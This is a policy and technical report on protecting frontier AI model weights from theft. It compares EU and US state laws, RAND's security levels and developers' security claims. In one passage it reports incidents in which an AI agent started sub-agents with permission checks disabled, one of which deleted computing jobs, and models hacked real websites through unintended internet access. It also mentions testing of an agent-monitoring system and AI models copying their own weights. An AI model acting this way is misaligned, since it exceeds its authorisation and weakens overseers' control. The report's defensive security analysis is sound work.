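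A model that stays inside the company may never have a deadline for its report. The Code also requires little public disclosure, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised it in July 2025 for requiring only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

Under the Code, the exfiltration of weights, meaning their unauthorised copying or transfer, counts as a serious cybersecurity breach if it amounts to a serious incident. The provider must submit an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved.

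### What changed from the March 2025 draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required providers to meet a fixed level on RAND's scale of weight security, which runs from SL1 to SL5.

| | March 2025 draft | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of security | "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" | The provider's own Security Goal, with a minimum |
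| Outside attackers | "well-resourced and motivated non-state-level adversaries" | About ten professionals with up to €1 million, and "other expected threat actors" |
| Stronger attackers | RAND SL4 or equivalent if the provider reasonably foresees attackers at OC4, the second-highest step on RAND's scale | No named level |
| Quality of measures | "state-of-the-art security mitigations" | "appropriate security mitigations" |
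| What is protected | Unreleased weights, plus training data, training code and algorithmic insights | The models and their physical infrastructure |

The final Code is weaker than the draft, mainly because it drops the explicit trigger for stronger security. Removing the term "SL3" mattered less. The glossary's description of the minimum outside attacker closely follows the attacker that RAND designed SL3 to stop, so the minimum protection required against criminals is roughly the same. Under the draft, a regulator could have applied the trigger by asking whether the provider foresaw OC4 attackers. Under the final Code, the regulator has to argue from the words "other expected threat actors" and then work out what level of protection follows.

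That trigger posed a legal difficulty, however. The drafters noted in an example elsewhere in the draft that SL4 measures "do not yet exist and are the subject of active research", so a provider that foresaw OC4 attackers would have had to research and implement measures that nobody could yet buy or build. On the Kalkar scale, such a duty is closer to the state of science and technology, the standard for nuclear reactors, than to the state of the art. Whatever the drafters' reasons for removing the trigger, the final wording fits better with a duty to use the best protection that exists.

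The change has affected the documents that developers work from. An earlier version of a safety framework template by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked for "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The August version (METR, 2025), which came after the final Code, refers instead to protection against threat actors.

### Who has signed the Code

Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta refused to sign.

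Meta is still bound by Article 55, but it has to show that its protection is adequate without relying on the Code. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. Signatories have an easier route because Article 55 lets them rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but regulators will assume compliance only if a provider meets harmonised European standards. CSET describes the Code as giving this "presumption of conformity" too, but Article 55 does not. The AI Office could therefore accept that a signatory had followed the Code's procedure and still find its Security Goal too modest.

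### Disclosure and audit in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe their approach to cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

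SB 53 requires developers to describe their security practices in a published framework, but it does not require those practices to be reasonable, adequate or state of the art. Developers must also comply with what they publish, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that promises to encrypt every copy of its weights breaks the law if it leaves one unencrypted, but it is hard to see what would count as breaching a promise to "take security seriously". Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the framework vague.

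The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years, and the developer might not have to report the theft to California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections that reduced the risk of unauthorised access, including by "sophisticated actors". That was closer to a true standard, and "sophisticated actors" could have included nation-states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights.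 They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and follows the same model of published frameworks. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this is the first such requirement in any state.

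An audit makes it harder for a developer to claim protections it does not have. But auditors need a benchmark, and where the statute sets no level of security, the developer's own framework is the obvious choice. An auditor could then confirm that a company does everything it promised without asking whether those measures would stop a capable thief. The European Code also lets developers set their own security goal, but it specifies the minimum level of attacker they must protect against and lets the regulator reject the result. Of the laws compared here, only the European ones impose a substantive security standard.

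### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | Wording of the standard | Are state attackers named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Organisations that handle personal data; covers the weights only if they contain such data | Security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account "the state of the art" | No |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors; probably developers that sell access to models as a cloud service | Security "appropriate to the risks posed", taking into account "the state-of-the-art" | No |
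| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of systemic-risk models; disputed before a model reaches the market | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | No |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | Signatories with systemic-risk models, except models inferior to an openly available one | "appropriate security mitigations to meet the Security Goal" | No, but "other expected threat actors" can include them |
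| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None; developers describe how they "secure unreleased model weights" and must comply with their description | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None; a published framework, as in California | No; the amendments removed "sophisticated actors" |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | None; a published framework, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

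## The proposed security levels and the attackers they are built for

The scale in the March 2025 draft of the Code measures security by the attacker it should stop. RAND defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). A term such as "SL3" can refer either to the goal of stopping an OC3 attacker or to a benchmark, which is the list of measures that RAND considers the minimum for reaching that goal. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still fail to stop an OC3 attacker.

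### How RAND built the scale

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. The others were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The RAND team first defined the five attackers. It then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. These range from software flaws and stolen passwords to tampered equipment, bribery and physical break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods. The team included a few others because most experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts knew of cases that were not public.

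The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the method the measure counters, and revised the lists in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. Only companies that expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, rather than just criminals, need defences against those eight.

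### The five attackers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use the 2024 definitions and reproduce them in full:

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | SL2 |
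| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but fewer resources | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

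The classes describe operations rather than the countries that run them. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5. A developer might therefore be able to resist a foreign intelligence service's routine operations but not its most capable ones, although both would be called "nation-state attacks."

The budgets understate the resources behind an attack. Ten million dollars for 100 people is $100,000 each, which would cover little more than a year's salaries. RAND explains that states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, so one more operation costs them far less than building the capability from nothing. RAND is also less confident about the highest level. It defines SL4 as likely to stop most OC4 operations, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 ones.

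The Code of Practice's minimum outside attacker matches the OC3 outsider on every point in the table, except that its budget is in euros. The Code lists insiders separately, while RAND includes them in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment. The Code's minimum covers slightly more than OC3 because its insiders include self-copying AI models.

The Code matches SL3 on the attacker to defend against, but not on the measures. For example, SL3 includes tests by an elite outside team, whereas the Code requires simulated attacks only "as appropriate". A provider can therefore follow the Code's list without meeting the SL3 benchmark.

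### SL3: fewer copies and fewer people

SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary security practices. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, requires hardware keys for sensitive access and installs updates promptly. It does not yet defend against its own staff, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already be inside, as an employee or with an employee's stolen account, and who may know a zero-day. The company therefore keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Anyone who needs another full copy, perhaps for a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive. Limiting copies works because a thief needs only one and will look for the worst-guarded. It also makes other controls possible,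 since a company can monitor only the copies it knows about.

Access to a file normally includes the ability to copy it. Under SL3, even authorised staff reach the weights only in ways that make copying hard, and RAND offers three:

- Staff use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- Staff run any code they like, but in an environment that limits how much data can leave it.
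- Staff work freely on an isolated computer, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

The first option requires careful review, because a function can look harmless and still leak the model. For example, if a function returns one weight per request, someone can call it repeatedly until they have every weight.

Under the second option, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year. A model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, so its limit would be 20 gigabytes a year. RAND warns that a thief might need only 4 bits per weight, or 500 gigabytes, but extracting that much would still take 25 years at this limit.

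RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could release 600 gigabytes a year, so an intruder who controlled all of them could have the 4-bit copy of a model this size in ten months. Quotas are useful for dividing a limited allowance, but the total limit has to be set first.

For SL3, RAND proposes that at most 100 people have output-limited access, 50 have access to the isolated computers and 20 can make copies. Some of its experts insisted that the total should be in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. SL3 also requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and staff with access to go through extensive screening every six months. Outside testers receive employee credentials and the source code. The company also needs two independent layers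 of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

### SL4: limits built into hardware

RAND's proposed defenses against OC4 no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. A state may know many zero-days, so the company must assume that an intruder can take over any ordinary program. SL4 therefore moves the main controls into equipment that an intruder cannot reprogram remotely.

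The company places the weights in physically separate set-ups with few, well-defined connections to the outside. Each connection passes through specialised hardware that handles simple requests to the model but cannot run arbitrary code. A physical restriction, such as a low-capacity cable, limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a total of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year but says the right figure needs more research. For the two-terabyte model, 5 percent is 100 gigabytes, so a 500-gigabyte 4-bit copy would take five years to leave. That may be long enough, given how quickly models lose their lead.

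Such a limit suits research better than a popular public service. If 100 million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the service would send out 400 gigabytes of text daily and use up the yearly allowance in six hours. RAND lets a developer have many set-ups, each with its own allowance, so the developer could spread this traffic over about 1,500 of them. But an intruder who controlled many of the set-ups could take a different part of the weights from each. The experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some thought very useful and easy to work under and others thought ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind.

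Confidential computing addresses another weakness. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them. With confidential computing:

1. The chip generates a key inside a protected area and never releases it.
2. The weights reach the chip encrypted under that key.
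3. The chip runs only code that the company has audited and signed in advance.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the protected area and lets nothing out except the model's answers.

An administrator with full control of the surrounding computer would then see only encrypted data. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the most promising next step, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips and did not resist physical attacks.

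SL4 also requires stricter control of suppliers. A company that configures its own systems correctly can still have its weights stolen if a program or component was tampered with before it arrived. At SL3, the company keeps an inventory of all software and expects suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as it is. At SL4, it runs only approved software with a verifiable record of how the supplier built it, and has the code in its hardware audited. It also vets its investors, since an investor could press it to share access or adopt a particular product.

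### SL5: cutting off the weights

At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Even people allowed into the room where the weights are kept cannot take large amounts of data out. The company also has to guard against side channels, which are unintended signals such as radio emissions or small differences in how long a calculation takes. It shields equipment and makes the model take the same time to produce every answer, so that an observer learns less from these signals.

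Suppliers face the strictest conditions here, because an isolated network gives little protection if the equipment inside it is already compromised. RAND wants the company to develop its software and hardware internally or buy them from an extremely reliable source, and to verify the design of key components mathematically. The number of independent layers rises from four at SL4 to eight. Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. For example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault.

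The exception for copies of the weights that serve customers is a serious gap, because RAND concluded that companies could not yet secure those copies to SL5 without more research and development.

### Cost, lost productivity and government help

RAND describes the burden of the higher levels mainly as lost productivity and time. This begins at SL3, where researchers would have to adapt or abandon many common tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, because those tools need full access to the weights. SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. A company with 4,000 employees would need 200.

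SL4 requires companies to give up significantly more convenience and efficiency, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet it, although a specialised service might. SL5 would change how companies build data centres, and parts of it could take years. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar view on protecting research ideas. They advise any company that might one day need the top levels to start planning buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks now.

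RAND has since become more optimistic about data centers that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 design for them and concludes that companies or governments could build it today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Because these data centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

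This revises the 2024 conclusion without reversing it. A building that runs a finished model on fixed software is much easier to isolate than a laboratory where researchers change the model every day. RAND also still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is in the available components, not in a tested facility.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released as version 0.1 in March, focuses mainly on training and research. Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 with about 100 people in its technical track, including security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching it on within six months of deciding to. The group thanks the heads or deputy heads of security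 at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former director of cybersecurity at the American NSA, though this does not imply that they endorse the standard.

The standard builds on SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the American standards agency NIST. Each entry reprints a NIST control and adds what SL5 requires beyond it, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to change. For example, one NIST control requires two people to approve certain commands, which the organisation chooses. The SL5 guidance applies this above all to operations on weights and their encryption keys, and adds that one of the two people must have the highest internal clearance.

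Thiergart and colleagues put the requirements with the longest preparation times first, because nobody can add a shielded building or a redesigned chip at short notice.

| Area | What the first version requires | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; weights in "Weight Enclaves" with a physical cap on outgoing data | How low the cap should be; whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state |
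| Buildings | Shielded rooms modelled on those in which American agencies handle intelligence | Whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms |
| AI chips | Memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips, protection against tampering | Whether suitable chips will be available in time |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring; always two authorised people in secure areas | Whether private vetting is enough without government help |
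| Supplies and data | Inspection of hardware; quarantine and screening of all incoming data | Whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data |

The enclaves would substantially change how developers work. Developers must test and sign all code before it runs in an enclave, so a researcher could not try out a few lines there and adjust them. Experiments that AI systems design would run elsewhere on the isolated network, without direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, so training one model across several sites might be infeasible. A speculative alternative is to carry updates between sites once a day.

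Chips are the clearest example of a requirement that a developer cannot meet alone. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of their isolation, and that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to protect against. Developers have to raise such requirements while a chip is still being designed. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia now designs confidential computing into every component of its newer systems. It also reports that 84 percent of respondents in a survey had trouble with attestation, the procedure for verifying a chip's identity and the software it runs.

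The first version leaves out most of the controls that SL5 would share with existing high-security standards, which its authors plan to map later. It also has no measures specifically against AI models that try to steal their own weights, though the authors expect defences against states to cover much of that danger. It covers training and internal use but not serving models to customers over the internet, because the authors expect models that automate AI research to be worth more inside the company than on sale. They may be right, but developers currently earn their revenue from customers, so most of them need to protect the weights of models they also sell access to, which the standard does not yet address.

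### A national sprint and sealed hardware

If companies cannot reach SL5 alone, a government could provide what they lack. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who also led the 2024 RAND study, proposes a two-to-three-year American programme covering hardware, software, staff, facilities and joint security operations. Federal agencies would improve staff screening, fund research into tamper-resistant hardware and share threat intelligence with developers. Every quarter, government hackers would test important AI systems by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot use.

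The largest item is a set of SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much like the American national laboratories. The government would first build small prototypes that run models but do not train them. The full facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a large sum but not out of proportion to the industry. Four American technology companies together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025.

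Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it immediately. This is sensible given the uncertainty about how dangerous models will become, because the buildings take years to construct, while a decision to use them could take weeks. But it assumes that the government can be trusted with the weights. RAND warns that its levels mostly concern foreign states, and that a developer's task is much harder if its own country's intelligence services use state power against domestic companies.

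Another proposal would shrink the area that needs the strongest protection. Banks and cloud companies already keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI, which would take in a prompt and return an answer while keeping the weights inside. *AI Security Priorities*, which ranked the field's needs with help from more than 20 leaders and experts, placed a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing, and they disclose that some recommendations could increase the company's business. The examples they give are testing and auditing standards, so the conflict bears less on these two rankings.

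Building the module will be harder than the comparison suggests. A key takes up a few dozen bytes, while frontier weights take up terabytes and have to pass through many fast chips for every answer. The seal would therefore have to enclose the chips, their power and their cooling, unless the chips themselves could protect the weights.

### How far to trust the levels

The scale rests on the opinions of 32 experts, who were most divided about the highest levels, where agreement matters most. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Some believed that the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most commented on only a minority of the attack methods, so some scores reflect the views of few people. More than half of the experts worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, which would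 have to pay for the measures.

Better evidence is hard to get, however. States hide their operations, and several of the government specialists told RAND that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-resourced states. A scale built only on known cases would underestimate the strongest attackers. RAND did use known cases as a check, and disregarded any claim that a method was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already used it. Expert judgment is a reasonable basis for choosing defences, but it cannot support precise claims about the difference between SL4 and SL5.

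The benchmarks are also provisional. RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects to correct them. Other organisations have begun similar work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares existing data centre standards with the threat from states and insiders. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, analyses security gaps in AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. Until that work produces an accepted standard, RAND's lists are the most detailed public starting point.

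A more basic problem is that an attacker needs only one way in. A company might have 60 of 61 measures in place and lose its weights through the one it lacks, or through a weakness that no list covers. RAND accepts this and includes testing in its benchmarks. At SL4, the company's own staff must try to steal the weights, by hand and with automated tools.

*Applying STPA* (Comer and Young, 2026) analyses an AI data centre under threat from a nation-state. STPA is a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works out what controls would prevent them. It ties each measure to a purpose, so a reviewer can see when a measure is missing or pointless. It still requires judgment, since Comer and Young found that only subject experts could refine the results accurately.

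These limits make the scale more useful for finding weak security than for certifying strong security. A company that lacks many of the SL3 measures and has nothing equivalent very probably cannot stop an OC3 attacker. But even if a company has all the SL3 measures, a regulator still needs to know how they performed when skilled people tried to defeat them.

### Attackers with AI

RAND's feasibility scores describe the situation in 2024, and AI is changing it. Nevo expects AI to strengthen especially those attackers who have few resources. The British and American government tests of hacking ability and the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, both from summer 2026, support this expectation.

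The attacker classes can accommodate this change. An operation counts as OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals, so two people with AI agents qualify if they can do the same work. More criminals will then reach OC3, and some may do part of the work that once required an OC4 operation.

The benchmarks are more vulnerable because they depend on how many zero-days (unknown flaws) each attacker is expected to have. SL3 has two independent layers of defence because its attacker might occasionally have a zero-day, and SL4 has four because a state has many. If AI makes zero-days easy to find, criminals could have as many as RAND expected only states to have. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of defeating any one layer has a 1 percent chance of defeating two truly independent layers. If AI raises the chance for each layer to 50 percent, the attacker has a 25 percent chance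 of defeating two layers, about 6 percent for four and 0.4 percent for eight.

The Code's minimum attacker becomes stronger in the same way. An attacking team can now spend part of its budget on AI, and a provider has to stop what such a team can do today. A provider that built its security exactly to the 2024 SL3 benchmark might therefore no longer meet the Code's minimum.

AI is less useful for giving criminals a state's other advantages, such as legal powers, intercepted cables and spies who joined a company years ago. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws first. Nevo expects defenders to be slower, because they have to evaluate and approve a new tool before relying on it, while an attacker can try it at once. Frontier developers have some advantage because they can use their newest models before outsiders can.

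Some of the measures at SL4 and SL5 work no matter how many software flaws an intruder knows. For example, a cable that can carry only 100 gigabytes a year limits even an attacker with a hundred zero-days to that amount. As AI gets better at finding flaws, physical limits like this become more useful to a developer relative to defences that depend on faultless software.

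## How well frontier developers protect their weights

Most frontier developers that say which attackers they defend against list criminals and rival companies, not foreign states. Anthropic has published the most detail, including which attackers it does not expect to stop. In December 2026, outside security reviews reportedly put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, though a careful thief would leave little evidence.

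### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The security part of the standard required protection against criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that singled out Anthropic and developed new techniques against it. Days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it also excluded attacks by insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

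The standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Version 3, from February 2026, relies less on fixed requirements for each level and more on risk reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. It keeps the ASL labels mainly as a convenient way to describe the company's two tiers of protection. A separate roadmap contains Anthropic's plans for stronger security.

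The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes a programme to protect ASL-3 weights against "most non-state attackers". It lists ten controls, which fall into four groups:

- Against stolen logins, staff need hardware keys and approved devices, holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks.
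- Against malicious software, staff devices run only approved programs, and Anthropic separates parts of its network that differ in sensitivity.
- Against copying, a second employee must approve access to the weights, outgoing connections are slow, and the cloud settings block anyone from writing weights to outside storage.
- To detect intruders, Anthropic collects logs centrally and scans them automatically for unusual activity.

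These controls work well together against an outsider. A criminal who tricks an engineer into typing a password into a fake page still lacks the hardware key, the approved device and the approved network. If the criminal takes over the engineer's laptop, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and copying out several terabytes would take long enough for someone to notice.

These controls do less against the attackers that Anthropic excludes, which are "sophisticated insiders" and states with capabilities such as novel chains of zero-days. An engineer with legitimate access already has the key and the laptop, and can probably give a colleague a plausible reason for a request. A state with enough zero-days may be able to defeat the software that checks keys and approvals.

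Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" by their access, not their skill, so the term is misleading. It covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer in debt could therefore qualify. The definition might also include staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, since Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4.6 through their clouds. Very few people at those companies are likely to have permission to access the weights themselves, but the definition covers access to the systems that process weights, which more people have.

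This exclusion puts Anthropic's target slightly below SL3, which RAND designed partly to stop insiders. Anthropic has some protections against insiders, such as the second employee's approval, but does not claim they are enough.

The Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, also requires a Security Goal that covers insiders, but Anthropic's security standard excludes the insiders best placed to steal the weights. This difference does not prove a breach, since Anthropic says that its risk report is not designed to cover every regulatory requirement and that it addresses any stricter ones in separate documents. A regulator should still ask Anthropic how it reconciles the standard with the goal.

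### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, 2026. A review on a cybersecurity blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that the appendix on weight security still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop these attackers. Anthropic has good evidence for this claim about its own security but much less about its competitors'. Whether a shortfall that every company shares excuses any of them is a separate legal question.

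Anthropic also gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder:

- It runs its models with more computing providers, some of which have weaker security than others, so attackers have more places to try.
- Models improve faster than defences, and a more capable model attracts more capable thieves.
- Developers are closing the other ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

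The third reason is persuasive, given how much effort Chinese companies have reportedly put into distillation. The first results partly from Anthropic's own choices. Renting from another provider brings in revenue but also adds risk. A company that argues it cannot secure every site should also have to explain why it needs so many.

The August report lists ten controls again, but the public version leaves out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the caveats, since they would show an attacker where to look. But readers cannot tell whether, for example, the rule about a second employee's approval has a few exceptions or hundreds. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from providers, so it could ask for the full version.

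*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes some incidents that cast doubt on whether the company would notice a theft. In one, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. According to the report, Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared, and someone copying a file would not have left such an obvious sign.

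Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but it still does not monitor every employee's use of AI on sensitive clusters. In early 2026, a tester from METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Other tools monitor for data leaving the network, so one safeguard might still catch a thief who evaded the other.

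The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar point about a larger failure. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when it searched its old records after OpenAI had a similar problem.

The August report also mentions a model for internal use only that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", which was then the strongest model Anthropic offered to customers. The internal model's weights may be Anthropic's most valuable, but the AI Act may not cover models that are only used internally.

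### What other developers promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased weights. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The promise doesn't specify a level of security, so what it means in practice depends on each company's own framework.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It lists layered defences, restricted access, supply chain security and independent audits. If a model reached the top level, "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. The framework does not commit the company to a RAND security level, so it is hard to tell which attackers its security is meant to stop.

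Unlike most developers, OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that models used internally may need more security than those on sale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which notes this, proposes requiring security for internal models strong enough to stop at least OC4 attackers (the routine operations of leading states), with technical and financial support from the American government.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale, because it recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for a model that could significantly help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. These recommendations don't describe the security Google actually has.

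Google's framework recommends only SL2 for weapons capabilities, which is surprising because SL2 is meant to stop only a lone professional. Google has signed the Code of Practice, which requires it to plan for a much stronger attacker. Google's actual security may well be better than its framework recommends, since the company also protects one of the world's largest cloud businesses. But for these capabilities, the framework is a poor guide to what the law requires.

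Under its February 2025 framework, Meta allows only a small number of experts to access its most dangerous models and promises to protect those models against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The European formula also takes available technology and cost into account, but it requires weighing the cost against the risk to other people. Under Meta's wording, a measure might be commercially impracticable simply because it would delay a product.

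xAI makes the boldest claim and provides little detail to support it. In its framework of August 2025, it states that its security is sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Anthropic claims to protect against *most* non-state attackers, which is more believable. A company that repeated xAI's claim in the framework that California now requires would be taking a legal risk, because developers there must comply with what they publish.

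Zhipu publishes the weights of many of its GLM models, so its weight security matters mainly before a release. That period can still be important. Moonshot AI, for example, sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, and the finished weights must have existed for some time before sales began, so a thief could have got the model early.

### The December 2026 reviews

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's (detailed in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level three on RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.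 Many other outlets repeated the rating, but they all relied on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies and not to particular models. This makes it imprecise, because protection can vary within a company. Anthropic, for example, gives its weaker models less protection, and the copies in a research cluster may be more or less secure than those that serve customers. The rating could describe a company's average security, its least protected copy or the protection of its best model.

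Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is serious because much of what SL3 requires can't be checked from outside. A reviewer would need to know how many people can copy the weights, how much data can leave each year and whether each of two layers of defence would hold if the other failed. Without access, a reviewer can miss measures that a company keeps secret and give it credit for others that it has documented but not implemented.

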